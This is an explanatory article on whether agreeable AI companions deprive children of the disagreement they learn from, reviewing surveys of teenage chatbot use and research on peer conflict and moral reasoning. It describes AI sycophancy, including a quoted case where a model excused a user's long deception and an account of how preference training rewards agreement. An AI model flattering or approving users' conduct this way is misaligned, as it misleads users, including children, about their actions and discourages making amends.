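# Agreeable AI Companions and Children's Need for Disagreement

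## What is the worry about chatbots that always agree with children?

An AI companion is a chatbot, app character or talking toy that someone uses for company, emotional support or personal advice. This includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them that way. A growing number of children and teenagers use AI companions, and some psychologists and children's advocates worry that these systems agree with their users too readily. Children learn much of how to get along with others from people who disagree with them, argue with them and make up afterward. A companion that always takes the child's side gives no practice in handling disagreement or making up.

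Suppose a ten-year-old girl is building a fort with two other children at break when a friend asks to join. She tells him no because he always wrecks things. That evening she tells a chatbot about it. An agreeable chatbot might reply that it makes sense she wanted to protect what she had built, that she can choose whom she plays with, and that setting limits is healthy.

Her father, hearing the same story, might ask what her friend did after she sent him away, and how she would feel if the others did that to her. Her older brother might point out that she broke his model last week and still expected him to play with her. The friend might answer that he knocked down only one wall, by accident, and that she can't come over on Saturday.

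Any of these people may be wrong. The father may not know how often the boy has spoiled a game, and the brother may only want to score a point. But each of them can add something the girl's account leaves out, and the friend can add the most, because he was there and she did it to him. The chatbot has only her account. She also has to keep living among these people, and if she wants the boy back as a friend, she will have to do something about it.

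The two children are having a conflict, which means open opposition between two people's views or actions, with or without anger or aggression. Repair means restoring a relationship after a misunderstanding or quarrel. The girl could do this the next day by explaining herself, apologising or saving him a place in the game. Friction is anything that makes dealing with people effortful, including disagreement, misunderstanding, waiting, refusal and other people's needs.

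### Warmth, validation, agreement and approval

Complaints about agreeable chatbots often fail to separate four things a listener can do: show warmth, validate a feeling, agree with a claim, and approve of an act. Showing warmth means taking a friendly, patient interest in the child. Validating a feeling means acknowledging that it is real and understandable, without necessarily agreeing with the belief or act that goes with it. A chatbot validates the girl's feeling when it tells her that it is maddening to watch a fort fall down. If it tells her that the boy always wrecks things, it is agreeing with a claim it has no way to check. If it tells her that she was right to send him away, it is approving of an act.

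A good teacher could be warm with her and validate her annoyance, and still doubt the "always" and disapprove of what she did. Someone can also respond coldly to a child while telling her that she did nothing wrong.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when the facts or the user's conduct do not warrant it. Social sycophancy is unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, outlook or self-image, rather than agreement with a factual claim. Praising the girl for shutting the boy out would be social sycophancy if she treated him unfairly. If he had been hitting people and she had already warned him twice, she might deserve the praise, and it would not be sycophantic. So nobody can identify sycophancy from the reply alone, without knowing something about what happened.

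Published definitions draw the line less sharply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tendency to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate" users, and the word "excessively" leaves room for reasonable validation. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes a tendency to agree with users and provide validation "rather than challenging their thinking". Under that definition, comforting a child starts to look like part of the problem, and it is hard to say what a better reply would contain.

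Approval can also be hard to spot. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who asked an AI model whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It credited the user with a good motive instead of judging the deception. The users in the research behind this example were adults, and they could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. There is little reason to expect a ten-year-old to do better.

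Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because people tend to rate agreement highly, and preference training adjusts a model towards responses that people rate or choose as better. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How many children use chatbots for company or advice

Estimates for American teenagers range from about one in eight to nearly three in four, in large part because the researchers counted different things.

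Robb and Mann give the highest estimate. They found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and that 52% used one a few times a month or more. Respondents first read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The examples were Character.AI and Replika, two services built for such conversations, but ChatGPT or Claude also counted if the teenager used them as companions. Chatting about one's day and role-playing with a character from a favourite show both counted, so the 72% could include teenagers who had done either only once, and briefly.

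In *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center report, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked instead about particular uses of chatbots, without the word "companion". Sixteen per cent of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The two surveys conflict less than their headline figures suggest. When Robb and Mann asked all their respondents how they used or viewed AI companions, 12% picked emotional or mental health support, the same share as in Pew's survey, while 9% picked friend or best friend and 46% picked a tool or program.

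Both surveys left out everyone under 13. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) included children from age nine. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, as had 29% of users aged 9 to 12. Since 86% of the whole sample used AI, the 37% amounts to about 32% of all the children, and the same calculation for the younger group gives nearly a quarter. Both results are well above Pew's 12%. Including younger children doesn't explain the gap, because they reported less of this use than the older teenagers did. The surveys were half a year apart, and their questions differed. Common Sense Media asked about "feelings or personal problems", which is broader than "emotional support or advice", and asked how often, with "less than once a month" among the possible answers. Only 13% of users discussed these things with AI weekly or more.

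The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises a newer survey from the same organisation. The survey combined chatbots and companions in one question and found that 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. These figures do not show how many children confide in chatbots or companions.

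Two further surveys asked about distress. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers the use of chatbots for mental health advice and includes people up to the age of 21. The Washington Times (2026) gives the exact share as 19.2%, up from 13.1% a year earlier. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. Nearly two-thirds of the foundation's respondents used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. But The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the foundation. Schools that sign up with a mental health charity may not resemble other schools.

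| Survey | When | Sample (US) | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17, national | Ever used an "AI companion", broadly defined | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17, national | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND | Nov 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21, national | Sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
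| The Jed Foundation | Oct 2025–April 2026 | Over 5,500 aged 9–17, in enrolled schools | Used a chatbot for schoolwork and also for company or in distress | Nearly two-thirds |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published Oct 2026 | 1,211 aged 9–17, national | Ever used "an AI chatbot or companion" | Nearly half of those aged 9–12 |

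The word "companion" may also leave out the children this worry is about. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He was using a general chatbot for reassurance and might well not say he has an AI companion.

British figures are less detailed. More than half of children aged 8 to 17 in the United Kingdom use AI tools, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom report highlights growing AI use among UK children online*, a summary of research by the communications regulator. Some teenagers use them for companionship, but the summary doesn't include the percentage who do.

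### Perry's defence of friction

*In defense of social friction* (Perry, 2026) is a two-page commentary in *Science* by Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It accompanies an article by Cheng and colleagues, whose adult participants came away from sycophantic chatbots surer that they were right and less inclined to reconcile. Perry makes a general case for the social friction that agreeable chatbots leave out. In TechCentral.ie's paraphrase, she claims that pushback, criticism and misunderstandings are essential for moral growth and a sense of responsibility.

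In the fort example, any reason will do as long as the girl explains herself only to someone who approves. Once the boy objects, she needs a reason he could accept, and she may find she has none. She also learns how her refusal affected him, which she could not have learned by thinking about her own annoyance, and that other people will hold her responsible for what she did. An approving reply that evening does not prevent her from learning these things, but it gives her less reason to go back and find out.

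Perry does not expect companies to correct the problem unprompted. Neuroscience News quotes her as writing that solutions are "unlikely to arise organically from current market incentives". She says developers could in principle optimise a system for a person's longer-term development, but that this aim fits badly with measures of engagement. Companies also have little reason to change course because the adults in the experiments judged the sycophantic replies more helpful and trustworthy, and were more willing to use such a system again.

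Children may have more to lose from agreeable chatbots than adults do, because they have had less practice at apologising and at seeing a quarrel from the other side. But a child also cannot easily escape friction. An adult who lives alone can go a weekend without being contradicted, while a ten-year-old has parents, perhaps siblings, and a classroom full of people she did not choose. Even if some friction is essential to moral growth, more is not necessarily better. A child who is bullied, or whom everyone misunderstands, gets more than she can learn from.

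### The argument step by step

Applied to children, the worry amounts to an argument in four steps.

1. Disagreement teaches children things that they would otherwise learn late or badly.
2. Chatbots supply much less disagreement than people do.
3. Chatbot use displaces exchanges with people, or changes what children expect of them.
4. So children's social learning suffers.

Even if children learn from disagreement, the kind of disagreement may matter. Two friends who argue over whose turn it is, but both want to keep playing, have a reason to listen to each other. If an older cousin settles the same argument with threats, the younger child learns something different.

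Whether chatbots agree with a child more than people do depends on which people she talks to. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that language models are 49% more likely than a human, on average, to affirm a person's existing point of view. But a child chooses whom to confide in, and she may pick the best friend who will take her side before hearing the whole story. The claim that chatbots agree more than people do is also the part of the worry that developers could make false, by building chatbots that disagree more.

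Displacement means using a chatbot for time, questions or confidences that would otherwise have gone to a person. The surveys are fairly reassuring about time. Among the teenage companion users whom Robb and Mann questioned, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less. But 33% of the same users had at least once chosen a companion over a real person to talk about something important or serious. A talk about a quarrel can take only ten minutes, so a chatbot could take over most of a child's confidences while barely reducing her time with friends. Still, only 5% of children in Common Sense Media's March survey said they would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first, compared with 56% who would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend.

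A chatbot could change what a child expects of her friends even if she spends as much time with people as before. Her friends might come to seem touchy or slow to sympathise by comparison. Robb and Mann found little sign in 2025 that teenagers preferred AI companions. Sixty-seven per cent rated conversations with AI companions as less satisfying than those with real friends, and 10% rated them as more satisfying, though some of the teenagers asked had never used a companion.

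The conclusion also depends on children not making up elsewhere for what they lose in this way. But 11 per cent of the teenage companion users in Robb and Mann's study said they had practised apologising or resolving conflicts with an AI companion and then used the skill in real life. Nobody checked their accounts with the other people involved.

The argument might also hold for only a minority of children. Common Sense Media found that among children who use AI, 48% of those who find it hard to make friends had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who find it easy. Of the children who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten, 16% named a chatbot as their first choice for such conversations, compared with 2% of the happiest. The survey cannot show whether chatbots contributed to the unhappiness or unhappy children sought them out. Either way,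 an average over all children could look harmless even if a lonely minority took most of their troubles to a chatbot that agreed with them.

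## What do children learn from being disagreed with?

The argument against agreeable chatbots starts from the claim that disagreement teaches children things they would otherwise learn late or badly. Psychologists have held versions of this view since the 1930s. They have tested it by having children argue with friends, parents, puppets and classmates, and by comparing children who have siblings with children who don't. In all of this research, the disagreement came from people or from puppets that people operated. Most of the research measured how children reason, not how they treat each other.

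### Piaget's account

The best-known explanation of how disagreement helps comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose book *The Moral Judgment of the Child* appeared in 1932. Piaget thought that in middle childhood, roughly the primary school years, children learn to reason about right and wrong largely through their dealings with other children. Kruger (1992), in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, and Laursen and Hafen (2009), in *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships*, both describe the process he had in mind:

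1. A child holds a view without having thought much about the alternatives, and another child contradicts it.
2. The contradiction unsettles her. Piaget pictured understanding as a balance between what a child already knows and what she meets in the world. She can absorb news that fits her ideas, but news that doesn't fit upsets the balance until she changes them. Psychologists call the upset state disequilibrium.
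3. Neither child has the authority to end the matter, so each has to give reasons and deal with the other's.
4. While defending her view, the child may find that it is weak. She may then give it up, or combine it with the other child's.

Piaget thought adults were less useful for this because of the third step. A child who disagrees with an adult usually gives way, and then has no need to reason. If a teacher tells the girl with the fort to let her friend in, she can obey without working out whether she was unfair to him. Her friend has no such power over her, so unless one of them shoves the other or walks off, they have to persuade each other.

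Piaget said little about what happens in a child's mind when a contradiction unsettles her. In the doctoral thesis *Disagreement prompts young children's metacognitive reflection*, Langenhoff (2024) proposes that children then start to examine how they know something, how sure they are, and whether their evidence is good enough.

Several experiments that Langenhoff ran or reviewed fit parts of this account. In one, pairs of five- to nine-year-olds in China, Kenya and the United States had to agree on which of two boxes held a reward. One child had seen where it was, and the experimenter had told the other. In all three countries, the children gave more reasons when their information pointed to different boxes than when it pointed to the same box. The more dominant child did not get his or her way more often.

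Another experiment tested whether a person's disagreement has an effect that contrary evidence does not. O'Madagain and colleagues showed three- and five-year-olds a reward going into one of two boxes. The children then either encountered physical evidence against their belief or watched someone else choose the other box. Five-year-olds tended to stop and check again in both cases, but three-year-olds did so only when a person disagreed with them.

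Whether children give in to disagreement can depend on how strong their own evidence is and what reason they are given. Schleihauf and colleagues gave some four- and five-year-olds strong evidence about which box held a reward, then had a puppet disagree. These children hardly ever switched when the puppet's reason was that the other box was its favourite colour, but they sometimes switched when it said it had seen the reward there. Children who had only guessed nearly always adopted the puppet's view, whatever its reason.

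Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) list four ways children in experiments have responded when a peer disagreed with them: they changed a belief, suspended judgement, raised objections, or tried to reconcile the conflicting claims. These are all immediate reactions, many of them to simple questions of fact. A child who looks in a box again after a peer disagrees has not necessarily become better at seeing the other side of a quarrel.

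### From conflict to the reasoning it prompts

Piaget's account leaves it unclear whether children gain from the disagreement itself or from the conversation that follows. Since the 1980s, researchers have increasingly credited the conversation. Berkowitz and Gibbs compared pairs of adults whose moral reasoning advanced after a discussion with pairs whose reasoning did not. The pairs who advanced did more of what they called transaction, or reasoning about reasoning, which includes criticising, extending or paraphrasing a partner's idea and clarifying one's own. Disagreement is one form of transaction, but a person can also transact by agreeing with an idea and developing it.

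Children seem to reason about ideas more with each other than with adults. Kruger and Tomasello (1986), in *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults*, found that 48 girls aged 7 and 11 reasoned about ideas in a larger share of their turns when talking with a girl their own age than with their mothers.

Kruger tested whether a girl's discussion partner affected how she reasoned afterwards. She recruited 48 girls with an average age of eight and a half from Girl Scout troops in Atlanta, nearly all of them white and all middle-class. Half, chosen at random, talked with a friend about two dilemmas involving fair sharing, and the other half talked with their mothers. Each pair had to keep talking until they agreed. Before and after these discussions, Kruger interviewed each girl alone about a similar dilemma and scored her reasoning on a scale from 10 to 50, with ten points for each stage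 of development.

The two groups started at almost the same level. Afterwards, the girls who had talked with a friend averaged 35.3 and those who had talked with their mothers averaged 32.5. The gap is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a respectable effect for a single conversation, but less than a third of a stage. It was statistically significant on a test for an advantage to the friends' group only, and would have been borderline on a test for a difference in either direction.

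Girls paired with a friend and girls paired with their mother did about the same amount of reasoning in their discussions, but of different kinds. With a friend, a girl commented unprompted on her partner's ideas in 12% of her turns, compared with 3% with her mother. Mothers asked a lot of questions, and their daughters answered by explaining themselves. Across the whole sample, girls who took an active part in the reasoning scored higher afterwards. The link was strongest among the mothers and daughters. The more they criticised and developed each other's ideas, the better the girl reasoned later (a correlation of 0.60, or 0.44 after allowing for her starting level).

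This suggests that a mother can be as useful as a friend if her daughter feels free to tell her she is wrong. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the difference between the groups. Kruger defined these styles of conversation after looking at her data, and there were only 24 mothers. Girls who argue with their mothers about fairness may also have done well anyway.

Laursen and Hafen draw a similar conclusion from later work. They report that another Kruger paper, from 1993, traced the advantage of arguing with peers largely to how often the talk called for elaboration, justification and critical thought. They also cite a 1993 experiment by Azmitia and Montgomery with preteens, in which constructive conflict was associated with better problem-solving among friends, particularly on hard problems. Conflict is constructive when it is calm or friendly and involves reasons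 and negotiation. If that is right, a child learns less from a partner who flatly contradicts her than from one who responds to her reasoning.

### An experiment with a disagreeing puppet

In ordinary arguments, a child hears an opposing view and has to defend her own at about the same time. Li and Tomasello (2022), in *Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments*, separated the two. They recruited 129 American children aged 4 to 5½, most of them white and from well-educated, fairly well-off families. The children talked about fairness, a subject on which children's ideas change in a known way as they grow. Young children want to give everybody the same, whatever the circumstances. Later they accept that a child who is hungrier or has worked harder might deserve more.

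In a study by Li and Tomasello, a researcher on a video call told each child six short stories and operated a hedgehog puppet called Hedgy. In one story, two boys want to play a game that one of them has played many times and the other has never tried. In another, two girls don't want to tidy up, one because she would rather play and the other because her head hurts. After each story, the child decided whether to treat the two characters alike or favour one, and Hedgy responded. Each child met one of four versions of Hedgy, which either agreed every time or disagreed every time, and either always asked for the child's reasons or never did. Hedgy never gave any reasons of its own.

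Hedgy then went off for a nap, and the child heard six new stories about sharing out cookies and punishing bad behaviour. This part was the same for everyone, and the researcher asked every child to explain each choice. For stories in which one person was more deserving, Li and Tomasello measured how often children favoured that person, and how often they both favoured that person and gave a valid reason, such as "he didn't have breakfast".

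| What Hedgy did | Children | Favoured the more deserving person, with Hedgy | Same, in the later stories | Same, in the later stories and with a valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, did not ask why | 31 | 19% | 24% | 19% |
| Disagreed, did not ask why | 33 | 41% | 45% | 33% |
| Agreed, asked why | 33 | 47% | 36% | 28% |
| Disagreed, asked why | 32 | 42% | 34% | 22% |

While Hedgy was there, disagreement and requests for reasons each roughly doubled the share of choices that favoured the more deserving person. Li and Tomasello give no standardised effect sizes, but their regression coefficients can be converted into odds. Disagreement alone multiplied the odds of such a choice by about 4.4, and being asked for reasons alone multiplied them by about 5.7. Combining the two helped no more than either one alone, multiplying the odds by about 4.0. Li and Tomasello suspect that children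 this young found it too hard to take in a contrary opinion and then immediately defend their own.

In the later stories, only the children whose puppet had disagreed without asking questions did reliably better than those whose puppet had agreed without asking questions. Their lead in choices backed by a valid reason, 33% against 19%, fell just short of statistical significance. Asking for reasons may still have a lasting effect, because the researcher asked all the children for reasons in the later stories, and those who had not been asked before may have caught up.

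Li and Tomasello point out other limits. Children talked to a puppet instead of a person, the later stories came in the same half-hour session, and all the stories were about fairness. Even in the best group, children favoured the more deserving person only about half the time. A partner who disagrees six times in a row is also strange, as is one who agrees and keeps asking why. Some children may have taken the repeated question as a hint that they were wrong.

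Another problem, which Li and Tomasello do not discuss, is that the disagreeing Hedgy sometimes told children the answer that the researchers counted as more mature. When a child wanted equal shares and one person in the story was more deserving, it proposed giving that person more. The agreeing Hedgy mentioned only the child's own answer. Some children may have improved because they heard a better idea, and might have done just as well if a friendly puppet had mentioned it without opposing them.

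Copying can't explain all of the children's improvement. Hedgy also opposed children who had already favoured the more deserving person, and the later stories had different subjects. Children whose puppet agreed and asked why also improved, at least while it was there, even though it never offered a better answer. But a cleaner test would use a puppet that agrees with the child and then mentions another possibility, or one that disagrees and proposes something worse.

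### Discussion in the classroom

Classroom programmes last longer than a video call, and the children in them argue with people they know. The most recent large trial is *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* (Gasser, Preisig and colleagues, 2026), which involved 704 Swiss children in 41 classes, with an average age of ten. The researchers randomly assigned 21 classes to a school-year programme, and the other 20 had their usual language lessons.

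Children in the programme first had nine short lessons on asking open questions, giving reasons, and building on or challenging what someone else has said. They then read up to four children's books about groups that leave somebody out and discussed them in small groups with a teacher. The researchers had trained the teachers to hand over control of the discussion and to play devil's advocate when children moralised too quickly.

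At the beginning, middle and end of the year, all the children read a new story about a conflict between fairness and loyalty, wrote down what the main character should do, and discussed it for about 15 minutes. In one story a boy has promised to show a newcomer around at break, and his friends press him to play football with them instead.

By the end of the year, children in the programme gave an average of 3.1 reasons per discussion, up from 1.7, while the comparison classes stayed at about 1.9. Claims without a reason fell by half in the programme classes and hardly changed in the others. Challenges to another speaker rose from 0.10 to 0.63 per child in the programme and from 0.05 to 0.09 in the comparison classes. In the children's own writing, the average number of moral reasons per answer rose from 0.36 to 0.68 in the programme and from 0.40 to 0.46 in the comparison classes. Answers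 that weighed fairness against loyalty remained rare, at 11% in the programme and 9% in the comparison classes.

These are good results for discussion, but it is hard to say how much disagreement contributed to them. Even at the end of the year, a child on average challenged somebody less than once per discussion and built on somebody's remark more than four times. Gasser and colleagues did not test which of these habits improved the writing. The comparison classes also received no equivalent of the extra training, attention and novelty, and children who had spent a year on books about exclusion may have learned what kind of answer adults like. The researchers did not preregister the study or check later whether the gains had lasted.

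An older programme for young adolescents put more weight on opposition. In Kuhn and Crowell (2011), *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*, pupils debated social issues with one another electronically over several years. They later wrote better-argued essays on new topics than pupils in a different programme. Extra attention is a less likely explanation for this result because the comparison group also had a programme. However, the essays measured only how well the pupils argued in writing.

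### Brothers and sisters

Children also quarrel with their brothers and sisters over toys, turns and who started it. Researchers have asked whether these quarrels help them understand other minds, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The usual test is a story about a false belief. In the one Li and Tomasello used, Anne puts an apple in the fridge and leaves, and Sally moves it to a backpack. A child who understands that Anne doesn't know it was moved will say she will look in the fridge. Most children learn to pass such tests between the ages of three and five. In Li and Tomasello's experiment, children who did better on the tests also favoured the deserving more often, whichever puppet they had met.

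*A Reciprocal and Dynamic Development Model for the Effects of Siblings* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2020), a review of sibling research, describes a study of how three- to five-year-olds argue with their siblings. Children who referred to what the sibling felt or intended did better on false-belief tests than children who talked only about their own wishes or who did not argue with words at all. This fits the idea that the reasoning in a quarrel matters more than the quarrel itself. But the causation could easily run the other way, since a child has to understand her brother's feelings before she can use them in an argument.

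Siblings also do more together than quarrel. Two-year-olds who cooperated more with an older sibling did better on such tests seven months later, and pretend play, in which children have to agree on who is who, also predicts good results. According to Hou and colleagues, children were unlikely to benefit from sibling conflict when their parents mostly dealt with it by scolding or threatening.

The evidence on whether having siblings helps is mixed. An early study found that three- and four-year-olds did better the more siblings they had. Later studies found that only older siblings helped, and others found that what mattered was the number of siblings aged one to twelve. A meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, supports this last finding. Several other studies found no link with the number of siblings or with birth order.

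Some of the studies that found a benefit from having older siblings found none from having a twin. This is a problem for Piaget's idea that children learn about other minds by arguing with equals. Twins are as close to equals as two children in a family can be, so if he were right, they should have an advantage.

### Is disagreement helpful, necessary, or only useful from a peer?

People who say that children need disagreement may mean that it helps, that children cannot develop properly without it, or that it has to come from other children.

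The evidence supports the claim that disagreement helps children, at least with reasoning and over short periods. The benefit isn't limited to questions of fairness. Langenhoff describes an experiment by Doise and Mugny in which five- to eight-year-olds rebuilt a model alone, then with a partner, then alone again. Those whose partner had seen the task differently improved more than those whose partner had seen it the same way. These experiments and classroom trials did not measure whether children who had met more disagreement were quicker to apologise or better at making up with a friend, though the worry about chatbots is mostly about this kind of conduct.

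There is much less evidence that disagreement is necessary. Walker, Hennig and Krettenauer followed ten-year-olds for four years and recorded them discussing moral dilemmas with parents and with peers. Li and Tomasello report that critical exchanges were not strongly related to how the children's moral reasoning developed. It developed more when their partners drew out their opinions, repeated them back and encouraged them. Kruger had found no such benefit from mothers' questions, but she looked at a single conversation and acknowledged that questioning might work better over a longer period. Gasser and colleagues taught several hundred children to challenge each other, yet they cite the four-year study when they write that challenges are "not strictly necessary" for gains in moral reasoning.

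Another test is to look at only children, who have no brothers or sisters to fight with at home. If children needed that daily rivalry, only children should be noticeably worse at understanding other people. The studies that Hou and colleagues review do not consistently show this, and several found no difference in theory of mind between only children and children with siblings. In one study, girls without siblings were better at taking another person's perspective than girls with older brothers, while boys seemed to gain a little from having an older brother. Where preschoolers with siblings do have an advantage, it may partly be that they develop these skills earlier, since nearly all children eventually pass the tests. However, one study suggests that the benefit of an older sibling lasts into middle childhood.

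The studies of only children count against the idea that children need rivals at home, but they don't show whether children could do without disagreement altogether. Children without siblings still have parents who refuse them things and classmates who want the same swing, and it would be hard to find a group of children who had grown up with no disagreement at all. Theory of mind is also different from social skill. A child may know where Anne will look for the apple and still be very bad at sharing or saying sorry.

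Most of the evidence suggests that children can learn from disagreement even when it doesn't come from a peer. In Kruger's study, girls gained more from talking with friends than with their mothers, but girls who argued with their mothers on equal terms also did well. Kruger also notes that in studies of planning tasks, children learned more from working with adults than with other children. A researcher's puppet changed the choices of four-year-olds, but whether a machine could do the same remains an open question.

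Disagreement from an adult can be even more powerful than disagreement from someone the child sees as an equal. *Disagreement reduces overconfidence and prompts exploration in young children* (Langenhoff, Srinivasan and Engelmann, 2024) reports two experiments with 136 American children aged four to six. Each child saw that blue square toys made a machine play music, and had to say whether the colour or the shape caused it. The evidence fitted both answers, but most children were sure of theirs. An adult then agreed or disagreed with them.

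When the adult knew no more than the child, disagreement lowered the child's confidence by 0.2 points on a four-point scale, and agreement raised it by 0.1. When the experimenter had introduced the adult as an expert, disagreement lowered it by 1.1 points and agreement raised it by 0.5. Children in the disagreement group also spent longer trying to find out the right answer, which they would have had little reason to do if they were only giving way to authority, as Piaget might have argued. The effect of agreement is just as relevant to chatbots, because a supposed expert who agreed with the children made them surer of something that nobody had shown to be true.

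One advantage of disagreeing with other children is that a child finds it easier to talk back to them than to an adult, as the girls in Kruger's study did with their friends. An adult who wants a child to learn from a disagreement probably has to let the child argue and sometimes win.

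## How much conflict is good for a child, and in what kind of relationship?

Most theories of conflict in close relationships predict harm, but Piaget and his successors predicted benefits, at least for children's reasoning. In their review, Laursen and Hafen try to reconcile these views by arguing that the effect of conflict depends on how often it happens, how people handle it, and how good the relationship is. Much of their evidence comes from adolescents' everyday quarrels with parents, siblings and friends.

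### Coercive, constructive and unresolved conflict

Laursen and Hafen sort conflicts into three patterns. In a coercive conflict, people are angry and threaten or use force, and one of them wins at the other's expense. A constructive conflict is calm and reasoned, and ends in a result that is fair to both. An unresolved conflict, whether heated or mild, ends when someone walks away or drops the subject.

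The quarrel over the fort could end in any of these ways. The girl could threaten to turn the whole class against the boy unless he leaves. She could let him in on condition that he only carries sticks. Or the bell could ring, and they might never mention the quarrel again. Laursen and Hafen say least about this last ending and propose no curve for it. Yet an approving chatbot may make it more common by giving a child less reason to go back to the subject.

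### The proposed curves

The same quarrel can both help and harm a child. A 14-year-old who argues with her parents about a curfew may become more independent but also more anxious. Laursen and Hafen therefore treat the harms of conflict, which include stress, depression and bad behaviour, separately from its benefits, which include independence, social skills and a better understanding of other people.

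They expect costs to fall as conflicts increase from none to the average, then rise sharply beyond it. They reason that someone who never has a conflict must be suppressing her own needs, and that a relationship that takes no account of her needs will feel distant and unsupportive.

A person who avoids all conflict should get few of its benefits. The first few conflicts should help a lot and later ones less, until more conflict brings no further benefit. Laursen and Hafen leave open whether the benefits then decline or stay level, and whether they peak at an above-average or below-average amount of conflict.

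They then propose different curves for different relationships and kinds of conflict. In the table, "benefits" means good outcomes such as social skill, so they can fall as well as rise.

| | Costs, as conflicts become more frequent | Benefits, as conflicts become more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| In a good relationship | Fall at first, then rise | Rise at first, then fall |
| In a poor relationship | Rise from the first conflict onwards | Fall from the first conflict onwards, and soon reach the bottom |
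| Constructive conflict | Fall quickly, then level off | Rise quickly, then level off |
| Coercive conflict | Rise steadily from near zero | Fall quickly, then trail off |

The balance between constructive and coercive conflicts may matter more than the number of either. A family that has one screaming row a month but talks through a disagreement every other day might do better than a family with fewer conflicts, all of them coercive. Laursen and Hafen draw the tipping point where the two kinds are equal in number, but only for illustration. They suspect the real one comes well before that.

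All of these curves are hypotheses that Laursen and Hafen drew to show what researchers should test. Some parts have much more support than others, and the contrast between constructive and coercive conflict has the most. Studies that find benefits always describe constructive conflict, and Laursen and Hafen know of no evidence that coercive conflict has any. They cite Herrera and Dunn, who found that the quality of toddlers' arguments predicted their social skills in early childhood, a measure closer to everyday conduct than the reasoning tests. Other studies link constructive disagreement with parents to higher self-esteem and a clearer sense of identity in adolescents.

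The curves for good and poor relationships are based largely on a single study of adolescents. Laursen and Hafen know of no evidence on whether a child can have too much constructive conflict.

The curves also don't account for age, because "remarkably little is known" about how the effects of conflict change as children grow up. Laursen and Hafen guess that quarrels damage younger children's friendships more often, but that the children suffer less because these friendships tend not to last anyway. So a curve that fits 15-year-olds may not fit 10-year-olds.

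They also expect the effects to depend on who the other person is. A quarrel with a friend puts the relationship at greater risk because a friend can leave, while one with a parent may do the child more harm because family ties last. Temperament probably matters too, since some people seem to enjoy an argument and others become anxious at even a slight provocation.

### Adams and Laursen's study of adolescents

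The curves for good and poor relationships come from Adams and Laursen (2007), *The Correlates of Conflict*, a study of 469 young people aged 11 to 18 from a culturally diverse community. Adams and Laursen looked at the adolescents' disagreements with their mothers, fathers and best friends, and at how good the adolescents felt each relationship was. They compared this with school grades and four kinds of problem: aggression, delinquency, withdrawal, and anxiety and depression.

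In good relationships, outcomes improved or held steady as conflict rose from zero to the average, then worsened steadily beyond that. In poor relationships, outcomes worsened with every increase in conflict.

Adams and Laursen single out an improvement in grades. Adolescents in better relationships had higher grades if they reported moderate conflict than if they reported little. Moderate conflict was associated with more delinquency and withdrawal in poorer relationships but not in better ones. A good relationship therefore seems to have kept moderate conflict from worsening those two problems, but this doesn't show that the conflict reduced them.

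Adams and Laursen measured everything at about the same time, so their results cannot show what caused what. A boy who skips school gives his parents something to argue about, so his troubles may cause the arguments rather than result from them. Dotterer, Hoffman and colleagues followed 168 mostly white, working- and middle-class families for two years and found signs of influence in both directions. Adolescents who had more conflict with their parents fell behind in school relative to where they had started. Low maths grades also predicted an increase in conflict, but only in families with less education. The first result fits poorly with the idea that moderate conflict helps a child's grades, unless the overall trend hides a benefit of slightly more conflict for adolescents who had very little.

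Alternatively, something else may produce both the conflict and the good grades. Parents who listen may raise children who speak up at home and also do well in school. These children would report a good relationship, some disagreement and high grades even if they had learned nothing from disagreeing.

Relationship quality is also hard to measure separately from the conflict. An adolescent who has just had a week of rows with her mother will probably think less of the relationship. "Poor relationship" may therefore partly mean "coercive conflict", and the two sets of curves may describe much the same thing.

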